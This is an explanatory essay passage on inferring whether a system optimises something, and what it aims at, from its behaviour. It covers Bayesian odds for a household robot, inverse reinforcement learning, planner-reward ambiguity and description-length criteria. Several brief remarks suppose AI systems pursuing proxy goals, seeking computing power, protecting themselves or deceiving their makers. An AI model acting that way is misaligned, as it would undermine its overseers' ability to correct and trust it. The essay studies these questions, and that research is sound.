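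The robot example has the same problem on a smaller scale. A policy that helps in exactly seven situations has 11.4 bits of optimisation power, but if the only alternative to chance is a robot that always helps, the policy must be due to chance. An observer therefore has to say what each explanation predicts in order to learn anything from the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the observer gives a 10% prior probability to the robot being built to help, and therefore always helpful, and 90% to its policy being drawn at random from the 65,536. The prior odds are 1 to 9. A random policy gives a helpful response with probability 1/4, so each helpful response to a new situation multiplies the odds by four. The probability that the robot was built to help rises to 0.31 after one such response, 0.64 after two and 0.88 after three. Seven multiply the odds by 4⁷ = 16,384, which brings them to about 1,820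 to 1 and the probability to 0.9995.

The observer can also predict the eighth response. It will be helpful for certain if the robot was built to help, and with probability 1/4 otherwise:

0.99945 × 1 + 0.00055 × 0.25 ≈ 0.9996

The optimisation prior makes this prediction possible. If the observer were sure that the policy was random, they could not use the seven responses to predict the eighth.

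If we assume that a robot built to help always does so, a single unhelpful response would rule out that it was built to help. That assumption is too strict for most real machines. Suppose instead that a robot built to help does so 95% of the time in each situation. If it helps in six of the seven tests, the odds that it was built to help are about 22 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. Allowing for mistakes weakens the conclusion a little but makes it much less sensitive to a single unhelpful response.

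The prior matters more. If the observer starts out thinking that one such robot in a million was built to help, seven helpful responses raise the probability to only 1.6%. Even a perfect record in all eight situations leaves it at about 6%. A 10% prior is modest for a machine in a shop, where nearly everything has a designer, but far too high for a pattern of craters on the Moon. Vanessa Kosoy's claim that intelligence rarely arises by chance is a reason to think chance explains the behaviour poorly, but it doesn't determine what prior to give the alternative.

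Neuroscientists often begin by assuming that the system they study was optimised. The *efficient coding principle* holds that neurons respond to the world in the way that conveys the most information about it, within biological limits such as the energy needed for firing. According to *Jointly efficient encoding and decoding in neural populations*, this principle has successfully predicted responses to natural stimuli in various sensory areas. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* notes that researchers can also use such principles as priors in the statistical analysis of their data. This is reasonable because natural selection has acted on sensory systems for a very long time.

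So far the observer has known what would count as helpful. An observer who doesn't know must use some of the evidence to work that out. Yudkowsky compares this to running a business. The observer spends evidence on establishing that there is an optimiser, what it aims at and how powerful it is, and should then make a profit by predicting the rest. Suppose the observer starts with 16 equally plausible objectives, and only one still fits after seven responses. That objective started with a sixteenth of the 10%, so its odds against a random policy are 114 to 1 instead of 1,820 to 1. The observer would need two more helpful responses to reach the same odds as if they had known the objective from the start. If all 65,536 objectives were equally plausible, the observer would never make a profit, just as with the twitching robot.

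### When helpful policies are simple

The calculation also assumed that all policies would be equally likely for a robot that nobody had built to help. Under a simplicity prior, policies with short programs are more likely, and some of those may be helpful.

Suppose again that calling the owner is the helpful response in every situation. "Always call the owner" might be a 5-bit program, whereas a list of eight unrelated choices needs 16 bits for the choices alone. If the observer gives the 5-bit program a probability of 1/32, instead of the 1/65,536 that its policy had before, helpful behaviour is much less surprising. After seven helpful responses, the probability that someone built the robot to help is then only 0.78, compared with 0.9995 before. The eighth response is still almost certain to be helpful, because a robot built to help and one that always calls the owner would both call.

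A simplicity prior favours short programs, whether or not they help. "Always wait" may have an equally short program, and in this house it never helps. If the helpful action changes between situations without any pattern, there may be no program shorter than a list of the right actions, and chance is about as unlikely to produce that list as before. So helpful behaviour is better evidence of design when the right responses are varied and hard to summarise, provided the observer knew beforehand what they were.

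### Robots built for seven situations

So far the observer has considered only one kind of design, but someone might have built the robot to help in exactly the seven situations tested and to do something unhelpful in the eighth. Suppose the observer assigns 9 points of the original 10% to a robot that always helps and 1 point to this alternative. Both designs would certainly help in all seven tests, so seven helpful responses almost rule out the random policy but leave the odds between the two designs at 9 to 1. The predicted probability that the eighth response is helpful is now about 0.90 rather than 0.9996, and repeating the seven tests wouldn't change it.

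The observer might reasonably give the rival hypothesis a low prior, because its description includes an exception. Specifying which of the eight situations is the exception takes 3 bits, which alone would divide the hypothesis's weight by eight under a simplicity prior. But the robot's history may justify a higher prior. If its makers had access to only seven of the situations during development, and kept whichever version did best in them, nothing they did favoured a robot that also helps in the eighth.

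In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, AI researcher Daniel Filan (2018) imagines developers who use reinforcement learning to find a neural network that earns a high reward. Unknown to them, the network they select chooses actions by how well they score on a different metric, which has so far closely tracked the reward. Filan would be wary of deploying this network because it might steer the world somewhere unwelcome once the metric stops tracking the reward. High reward in training is good evidence that the developers' search worked, but it doesn't show whether the network is pursuing an objective or, if it is, which of the objectives that agreed during training it is pursuing.

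### The bottle cap

Filan's post is best known for an example about that last possibility. Under several definitions, including Yudkowsky's and one by Caspar Oesterheld, a system optimises an objective, roughly, if the objective does much better than it would if the system were absent or did something random. The lid on a bottle of water meets this condition, because the water would probably evaporate or spill if the lid were missing or had a hole in it. But the lid is only a rigid object that someone designed to keep the water in the bottle, so it is optimised without being an optimiser. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.

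Filan accepts that Yudkowsky can answer this, because Yudkowsky also requires that no better description avoids talk of optimisation, and "a rigid object of this shape" describes a lid better. Filan is uneasy about this requirement, because some systems optimise badly in complicated ways that anyone could predict from their source code, and these should surely still count as optimisers. So he adds an example that is harder to describe mechanically. If his liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. By the simple test, his liver optimises his bank balance. It seems more accurate to say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion, and that evolution produced it while selecting for organisms that reproduce.

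A commenter suggested calling the lid and the liver "downstream" from an optimiser of the relevant objective instead, again judging by how much worse the objective would do without them. Filan replied that this would make the Earth's crust downstream from an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer hotels without it. The commenter added that the optimiser must be one of the system's causes, which excludes the crust but may not be enough for the liver. Still, an observer of the robot can conclude something close to what the commenter suggested, since helpful behaviour is evidence that there was an optimiser somewhere in the robot's history.

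Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the test also fails in the opposite direction. He borrowed a type of thought experiment associated with Harry Frankfurt, in which a person decides to do something without knowing that someone else would have made them do it anyway. We can imagine a similar case in which the robot works out the most helpful action in every situation, but a hidden supervisor would take over if it made a mistake. If we replaced the robot's program with random numbers, the owner would get exactly the same help. The test would then classify the robot as not optimising anything, even though it compares its options every time.

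A system can also be both an optimiser and the product of optimisation. The online essay *Optimisation* points out that every system guided by predictions ultimately came from selection.

Like the thermostat, the eight-situation robot might compare the results of its actions or just follow a table, and no record of its responses can make one more likely relative to the other. Avida provides a real example, in which two programs subtract by unrelated methods. The shortest program for subtraction has five instructions, while another has ten and uses a different kind of arithmetic. As Hazen and colleagues explain, Avida rewards a program for completing the task, however it does so.

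Yudkowsky's measure also applies to optimised things. He calls a Toyota Corolla an optimised object because it is useful for other ends, without suggesting that the car wants anything. He also observes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue put in their effort once, while the machine had to search for good moves in every game. If it had instead been a list of perfect replies, whoever wrote the list would have done all the searching.

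Some readers of Filan's post doubted that there is a fact about whether a system is an optimiser. One compared bacteria to the bubbles in a pan of boiling water, which also grow, move, divide and disappear, and argued that we see an optimiser only where we don't understand the mechanism. Filan disagreed, saying that he could fully understand a program that runs UCB, a standard algorithm for choosing between options with uncertain rewards, and it would still seem to him to be optimising. He thinks that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, partly so that developers could check a program for optimisation before running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed such a definition.

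## What can be inferred when that assumption is dropped?

Suppose an observer knows nothing about where the eight-situation robot came from, and treats all 65,536 policies as equally likely. The robot gives seven helpful responses in a row. Only four policies fit that record, one for each action the robot could take in the eighth situation, and only one of the four helps there. So the probability that the eighth response is helpful is 1/4, the same as before the tests. It would also be 1/4 if the robot had failed all seven tests. With a 10% prior that someone built the robot to help, the same seven responses raised the probability of a helpful eighth response to 0.9996.

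Under this *flat prior*, what the robot does in one situation carries no information about what it will do in another, however many situations are tested. If there were 80 situations and the robot had helped in the first 79, its last response would still be helpful with probability 1/4. Simple patterns don't help with prediction either, so having waited seven times doesn't make the robot more likely to wait an eighth time.

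The same symmetry holds between objectives. An objective for this robot is a table giving the right action for each situation, so there are 65,536 possible tables too. Each policy is the sole optimum for exactly one table, the one that lists the actions the policy takes. The earlier counts apply with policies and objectives swapped, so any given policy scores badly on most tables. Averaged over all the tables, every policy takes the right action in exactly two of the eight situations, because a quarter of the tables agree with any given action. By that average, a robot that does what its owner wants is no better than one that doesn't.

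It therefore isn't enough to assume that someone optimised the robot for something. If a builder picks a table at random and makes the best robot for it, every policy is again equally likely.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, as Ng and Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), instead assumes that the agent behaves optimally in an environment the observer understands. The observer then infers the agent's *reward function*, a utility function that scores each step, from its policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy with a high total reward.

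For example, suppose a robot can stay where it is or move between a kitchen and a hall. It earns a fixed reward for each step in the kitchen and a possibly different one for each step in the hall. We see it go to the kitchen and stay there. Ng and Russell's condition is that, in every state, the observed action must be worth at least as much as taking any other action once and then returning to the usual policy. Here, that requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the hall's. Kitchen and hall rewards of 1 and 0 meet the condition, and so do 10 and 9, or −1 and −5.

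Rewards of 0 and 0 also meet the condition. When every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the one we observed. In larger environments the condition becomes a long list of linear inequalities, but a reward of zero everywhere still satisfies all of them.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. They favoured rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and penalised large rewards. This rule of thumb usually excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but the behaviour does not show that the agent's real reward has a wide margin.

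Many later methods allow for mistakes by assuming the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. If one action is worth 2 units more than the only alternative, the agent takes it 88% of the time. Random mistakes then do little harm to the inference, but systematic ones can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose someone resolves every morning to skip the afternoon doughnut but eats it every afternoon. Anyone using a method that allows only for random errors will infer that this person prefers to eat the doughnut.

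### Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. It explains the agent's policy using a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

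The observer is assumed to know how the environment works and to know the agent's policy, which is what the agent would do in every possible situation. This leaves no behaviour to predict. The remaining task is to find the planner and reward that produced the policy.

Suppose the household robot helps in seven situations but, in an eighth, ignores spills in the dark. Three explanations predict the same action in all eight situations, so no further test can separate them. The most natural is that the robot aims to help but has a poor camera. It may instead see perfectly well and prefer spills to stay on the floor at night. Or it may aim to annoy its owner and almost always misjudge how to do so.

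Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because every reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three planner-reward pairs that are especially easy to construct.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else |
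| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The first reward is the 1-or-0 utility function again. The three pairs make identical predictions, but a machine that inferred a reward from a person's behaviour and then maximised it on their behalf would act very differently depending on which pair it chose. With the first reward, it would repeat everything the person does, including the mistakes. With the second, it would do anything except what the person does. With the third, it would have no reason to do anything.

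Manipulative advertising is a familiar, less extreme version of this problem. When a manipulative advert persuades people to buy a product, a system that assumes buyers are rational will conclude that they like the product. But the sales figures also fit the explanation that the advert overrode what they wanted.

Without some limit on the planner, the helper can't rule out a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that for any policy the helper adopts, some reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which. Pressing the wrong button means a loss of 2 points compared with pressing the right one. Choosing by a coin flip gives an average loss of 1 point, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

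### Why a simplicity prior doesn't exclude the odd pairs

The usual way to avoid such results is to prefer simple explanations (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length and argue as follows.

Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits generates the policy, so the policy's description is at most slightly longer than that of the shortest such pair. Each pair in the table can in turn be built from the policy with a few instructions. The greedy planner, for example, is a short loop that compares the available actions, and its reward checks whether an action is the one the policy would choose. The three pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair. If the shortest pair takes 1,000 bits and the extra instructions take 20 in total, the greedy pair takes at most 1,020.

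The intended pair, which describes what the person really wants and how they fall short, has a similar rival. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the behaviour stays the same. The new pair describes someone who wants the opposite of what we thought and consistently fails to get it, and its description is longer only by the two minus signs.

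These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the intended pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair takes an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as reversing a sign or looping over actions, have short programs.

They also consider a prior that penalises programs for running slowly. The greedy planner looks inefficient because it runs the whole policy once for every available action, while the indifferent planner runs it only once. But if the greedy planner has access to the reward's source code, it can recognise that the reward merely copies a policy and run that policy once, directly. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs in the table, but not a pair that treats the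 robot as indifferent in four situations and greedy in the other four.

The argument so far shows that the odd pairs are nearly as short as possible, but not whether the intended pair is shorter still. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is much longer, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of that effect and of hundreds of others. They add that people disagree about what is rational. Participants asked about a well-known puzzle over lotteries gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Since the policy doesn't determine which answer is right, the intended pair must contain extra information. Armstrong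 and Mindermann can't prove this step and label it a conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most of us think it is reasonable to pay more for chocolate because it tastes better, and a mistake to pay more because of a social security number. The behaviour shows only that both affect how much someone pays. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* the case cannot establish what *ought* to be. Since people often agree about one another's wants and mistakes, they must already share many such assumptions.

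### Could Occam's razor be sufficient after all?

A critic replied that the same argument would discredit physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and the laws that act on them. We could instead say that the universe began as an empty void, and that the only law is a list of everything that happens afterwards. Or we could put the whole list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These explanations are almost as short as the shortest one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor can't help us find the laws of nature.

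The critic mainly objects to the conjecture, arguing that the intended pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour, just as the true laws and initial conditions may be the shortest way to generate the history of the universe. The greedy pair would then be longer, because the shortest way to describe the policy inside it would be to run the intended planner on the intended reward. The critic also thinks the long failure to find a simple account of human rationality proves little, since physicists haven't finished their work either.

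When we judge people's motives in everyday life, we seem to rely partly on simplicity. Suppose someone donates little, donates only in public, and chooses ineffective charities. Many of us would believe that this person wants to look generous, which is a simpler explanation than saying that they care deeply about the poor and adding a separate excuse for each of these facts.

Armstrong answered that the comparison with physics fails because physicists try to predict what happens, including in experiments nobody has run. The equivalent task here is to learn the person's policy, and the argument starts with an observer who already knows it. Physicists could finish their work with unlimited data and computing power, but the observer would still have to decide which parts of the policy are mistakes. The critic disagreed, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances,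 which they can't learn from a bare list of events.

Armstrong also defended the conjecture directly. The intended pair determines both the policy and a detailed record of how far the person falls short in each situation. The odd pairs determine only trivial records, such as the greedy pair's, in which the person never makes a mistake. So the intended pair must be longer than the odd ones unless there is a short way to calculate the detailed record from the policy, and nobody has found one. The critic replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because the shortest program for the policy might already contain the intended planner and reward.

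Their disagreement is over whether the shortest description of a person's behaviour already separates what the person wants from how that person goes wrong. If the intended pair is the shortest, at 1,000 bits, a simplicity prior favours it over a 1,020-bit greedy pair by about a million to one. If the intended pair takes 1,100 bits, the prior favours the greedy pair by 2⁸⁰ to one. No observation can change either ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

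The critic is right that the paper leaves this open, and that a difference of a few bits still matters. For people, though, Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture seems more likely. As a commenter on the critique remarked, it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximise and that drove their behaviour. The critic also suspected that Occam's razor would be insufficient, partly because a better theory of the brain may not divide it into a planner and a reward. The critic's hypothesis is more plausible for a chess program that consists of a scoring rule and a search, because its programmers wrote it in those two parts.

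Another commenter suggested using what people say about themselves, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching television", as evidence of which behaviour is a mistake. Armstrong pointed out that speaking is also behaviour, so the observer needs an assumption about when such remarks are true. That assumption is probably reasonable for a friend, but it is much less secure for a machine that has learned to talk by imitating people.

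### Watching a rational agent in chosen environments

An observer who can assume that the agent is rational can learn much more. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes between ambiguity due to limited observation and ambiguity that no experiment can remove. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, changing them to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 doesn't affect any decision in any environment, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero in every state either, so Amin and Singh require a method to succeed only when the agent cares about something.

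Dropping the assumption can remove the rest of the ambiguity. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It might value only x, or it might also value square y, but less. If the experimenter moves the walls, the agent may start going to y whenever y is within 4 steps and x is at least 11 away. This would show that the agent values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

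Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best remains. A second tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter improves the odds of the gamble if the agent prefers to stay and worsens them if it prefers the gamble. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the value of the state.

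The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, each tournament takes seven rounds, and seven rounds of gambles are enough to find every value to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole procedure takes 21 environments.

Few experimenters have that much control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5 points, even in the best set-up they tried. When several mazes are available, they recommend choosing each new one to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, and they prove that this is close to the best strategy.

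Vanessa Kosoy has made a related argument about a rational player in a game with many decisions. Any policy the player might choose is the best one under some set of utility functions. Kosoy expects this set to narrow as the game becomes more complex, so that a point near its centre becomes a good estimate of what the player wants. For example, suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. If the player prefers some third outcome to an even chance of the best or the worst, that outcome is worth at least 0.5. If the player would give it up for a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, it is worth at most 0.75. More decisions help only if they involve such trade-offs, because moves that never put the third outcome at stake provide no information about its value.

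Kosoy hoped to extend the method to imperfect agents by attributing their mistakes to a lack of time to think. Someone in a hurry might choose a homeopathic pill, but switch to a conventional one after working out what a controlled trial implies. The inferred utility function would then favour whichever pill works. Another researcher objected that real people and committees haven't reached the consistent behaviour that this kind of inference requires. Kosoy acknowledged that searching for a utility function and initial beliefs at the same time could make the data too easy to fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs are extreme cases of that problem.

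Their observer already knows what the agent would do in every maze, so Amin and Singh's experiments would not remove the ambiguity either. The experiments work only if the agent chooses optimally each time. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list further conditions, including that the agent can see its whole environment and transfers its goal perfectly to new ones. They think agents based on language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. The agent they tested chose the best move less often as its mazes became larger and more cluttered.

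### Ambiguity within a single environment

An observer can often watch an agent in only one environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several rewards can then fit the agent's behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. How much the observer can infer about the reward depends partly on whether the agent makes mistakes. Someone who always chooses tea reveals nothing about whether they prefer coffee to water. If they choose tea 70% of the time, coffee 20% and water 10%, a Boltzmann model implies that they prefer coffee to water.

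*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, its behaviour is enough to rank every policy in that environment from best to worst. If the agent is perfectly rational, the observer can usually identify only the best policies. An agent's mistakes are therefore useful evidence, as long as the observer knows what kind to expect.

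Even a Boltzmann-rational agent leaves some ambiguity about its reward, which becomes harmful when conditions change. Suppose the robot that moves between the kitchen and the hall, with a discount factor of 0.9, now gains an extra 9 points for entering the kitchen, loses 10 for leaving it and loses 1 for each further step inside. If it enters and leaves at the next step, the changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it enters and stays forever, they add up to 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is also 0. The new reward therefore ranks policies as the old one did, and no behaviour can show which one the robot has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general rule, in which each state is assigned a number and the reward changes by the discounted number of the next state minus that of the current one. Here the numbers are 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall.

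If an engineer gives the new reward to a robot with a discount factor of 0.5, entering the kitchen and staying there is worth an extra 8 points, so the robot may go there for a bonus that had no effect at 0.9. A smaller change in the discount factor would leave a smaller error, but the bonus and charges could be a thousand times larger and still cancel out at 0.9, and the error would then be a thousand times larger too. So Skalse and Abate can prove that any difference in the discount factor, however small, may make the inferred reward as wrong as possible by their measure.

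Small changes in the environment cause the same problem. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. Rewarding each with 1 point gives the same expected value as rewarding the first with 1,000 and the second with −998. If the probability of the first result rises to 51%, the expected value stays at 1 under the first scheme but rises to about 21 under the second. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that combining behaviour from several environments can reduce the ambiguity for certain noisy agents, much as Amin and Singh found for optimal ones.

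### When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

These results all assume that the observer has the right model of how the agent chooses. No simple model describes people accurately, so Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far behaviour can depart from the model before the inference fails. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that even a slightly wrong model can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

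Some wrong assumptions do less harm than others. A method that assumes perfect rationality fails under any departure from it. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about how noisy the agent is and still rank every policy correctly. If the observer only needs to identify the best policies, it is enough that the agent tries every action sometimes and takes the best one most often. But these methods can fail badly if they assume even a slightly wrong discount factor. This is a serious problem for inferences about people, because psychologists have found that people don't discount the future by a constant factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to such agents.

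Skalse and Abate also find that a tiny error in measuring the policy can reverse the inferred reward. If someone chooses tea 50.1% of the time and coffee 49.9%, a small sampling error can make coffee look like the favourite. However, their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent to everything. They accept that such agents are unlikely and that it would be natural to exclude them, so this result is less worrying than the one about discounting.

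A wrong assumption about the agent's beliefs can mislead an observer just as much. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with three kings and two tens, and only a player holding the other two tens could beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and infer from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are opposites, but in both cases Alice acts rationally on her beliefs.

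Economists face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, a person's choices don't determine their rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Sometimes we can reasonably fix one of these in advance. For example, if we assume that a serving tennis player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, the player's choices can reveal what they believe about their chances. Alice's call would be just as informative if we already knew that she wanted the money.

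*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses cases in which the reward is already known to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. A system trained this way could learn about systematic mistakes that nobody has described. The method still assumes that new agents make mistakes in the same way as the agents in the examples.

A more cautious observer can consider every explanation that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every model of the world that an agent might have, given its past behaviour, and calculates bounds on what it might do in new circumstances. Because the bounds cover every possibility that the data allow, however improbable, they may be too wide to be very useful.

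## When is an objective a shorter description than the behaviour itself?

The 1-or-0 utility function fits a twitching robot perfectly, but the robot's behaviour has a much shorter description. One line of Python that prints "twitch" over and over predicts what the robot will do. We could also predict it from the utility function, using a program that models the whole world, works out the consequences of every movement the robot might make, and picks the movement that scores best. That program would be far longer and no more accurate.

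In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez uses this comparison to propose that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser of expected utility. The one-line program that predicts the twitching robot has to grow if the twitches follow a complicated pattern or stop at a particular time. Fernandez expects it to stay shorter than a program that models the robot as a utility maximiser, as long as it can exploit regularities in how the robot is built.

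Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system *seems* goal-directed to an observer if treating it as a maximiser is that observer's best way of predicting it. The best way can be the one that takes the least effort. For example, someone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move on paper, but it is usually more sensible to ask what a good player would do and accept a few wrong predictions. This version depends on the observer's abilities and purposes, whereas the shortest-program version depends only on the programming language, and changing the language alters the lengths by at most a constant.

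Rohin Shah objected that the idea proves too much. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if they had goals, and for people without technical knowledge this may be the best model available. Shah asked whether they should therefore worry that their laptops will take over the world. The objection has some force, because Fernandez expects most systems that are best modelled as maximisers to seek computing power and protect themselves. Shah had already suggested, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, that calling something intelligent may partly mean that we don't know how it gets its results.

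One reply was that a mouse is goal-directed and harmless, so a good definition has to include harmless agents. On this view, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimisation power of our best model of it increases. That deals with the world takeover but still attributes a goal to the laptop. The shortest-program version handles the laptop better. "It wants to annoy me" is short, but it gives almost no information about which error message will appear next, so it isn't a program that predicts the laptop's behaviour.

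Another commenter liked the criterion but doubted that it would help answer the question people most want answered, whether a proposed AI system would deceive its makers. To apply the criterion, we would have to calculate the system's behaviour and compare it with that of many possible maximisers. Anyone who could do that could check the behaviour for deception directly. We could look at the system's design instead, but then we might as well use the design to work out whether the system would deceive them.

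This is a good objection to using the criterion as a complete test before a system has done anything, but it is weaker when the observer has a partial record of the system's behaviour. If a short objective accounts for a robot's responses in seven situations, it also predicts the response in an eighth, which nobody has calculated. The harder problem is that no general procedure finds the shortest program, so an observer can only compare the programs they have thought of.

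### A ledger in bits

Short explanations often leave something out, so a fair comparison has to count what they omit. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) states the usual rule, which is to add the length of the explanation to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and prefer the smallest total. Statisticians call this minimum description length.

The household robot faces eight situations and can take four actions in each, so it has 65,536 possible policies, and listing its action for every situation takes 16 bits. Suppose the owner's objective, combined with known facts about the house, determines which action is helpful in each situation. If 32 objectives are equally plausible, it takes 5 bits to state which one the owner has. If the robot always helps, those 5 bits can replace the list, which makes the description 11 bits shorter.

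If the robot helps in at least seven situations, the objective narrows the possibilities to 25 policies. Specifying one of them takes another 4.6 bits, roughly 3 for the situation in which the robot fails and 1.6 for which of the three unhelpful actions it takes. The objective therefore shortens the description of the policy by 16 − 4.6 = 11.4 bits, which is also the robot's optimisation power. Stating the objective takes 5 bits, so the net saving is 6.4 bits.

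| Description of the robot | Bits for the objective | Bits to pick out the policy | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of actions | 0 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Short objective, helpful in all eight | 5 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Short objective, helpful in at least seven | 5 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Objective that lists every right answer, helpful in all eight | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Objective that lists every right answer, helpful in at least seven | 16 | 4.6 | 20.6 | −4.6 |
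| Objective that scores everything zero | 1 | 16 | 17 | −1 |

An objective that lists all the right answers takes as long to describe as the behaviour it explains. One example is the function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else, which fits any behaviour but never shortens the description.

The figure of 6.4 bits overstates the saving because it assumes the observer had settled on "at least seven" in advance. If the description also has to state how many of the eight situations the robot gets right, and every number from none to eight is equally likely, it grows by another 3.2 bits, which halves the saving.

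The saving grows quickly with the number of situations. With 80 situations, a plain list of the behaviour takes 160 bits, and helping in at least 70 of them saves about 103 bits before counting the bits needed to specify the right answers. If the same 5-bit objective still determines every right answer, the net saving is more than 98 bits. Listing the right answers instead would take 160 bits, so there would still be no saving.

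However, comparing an objective only with a plain list of the behaviour can overstate the objective's advantage, because the behaviour may have a description shorter than the list. If the robot always calls its owner, the rule "always call the owner" takes about 5 bits, so a 5-bit objective is no shorter. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" for this reason. The thermostat has only four possible policies, so listing what it does takes 2 bits, and an objective could save at most 2 bits.

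### The telos margin

The online essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* bases a definition on a similar saving in description length. It starts from the saying that people are not utility maximisers but "adaptation executors", meaning that evolution gave us a collection of separate habits and drives. Any collection of habits is rewarded by some utility function, so the difference between the two is hard to define. The essay's answer is that for people the utility function may be hardly any shorter than the list of habits.

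It defines a system's *behaviour complexity* as the length of the shortest program that turns its inputs and memories into its actions. The *utility complexity* is the length of the shortest utility function that makes those actions optimal, plus a specification cost. To work out which actions are optimal, the essay assumes that the system begins with a simplicity prior over possible environments and updates it on experience. The *telos* (Greek for "purpose") is then:

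telos = behaviour complexity + C − utility complexity

The constant C is the length of the few instructions needed to turn any behaviour into a reward function that returns 1 for that behaviour and 0 for any other. Such a function always exists, so the telos is never negative.

Without a specification cost, the best objective for any system would be a function that always returns zero, because it is very short and makes every behaviour optimal. The essay therefore adds the number of bits needed to pick out the system's behaviour from all those that are optimal for the objective, giving simpler behaviours more weight. If we weight the robot's policies equally, all 65,536 are optimal for the always-zero function, so its specification cost is 16 bits. "Don't do the same thing in all eight situations" leaves 65,532 optimal policies, which reduces the specification cost by less than a ten-thousandth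 of a bit. An objective that depends only on what the robot does in four of the situations leaves 256, so its specification cost is 8 bits.

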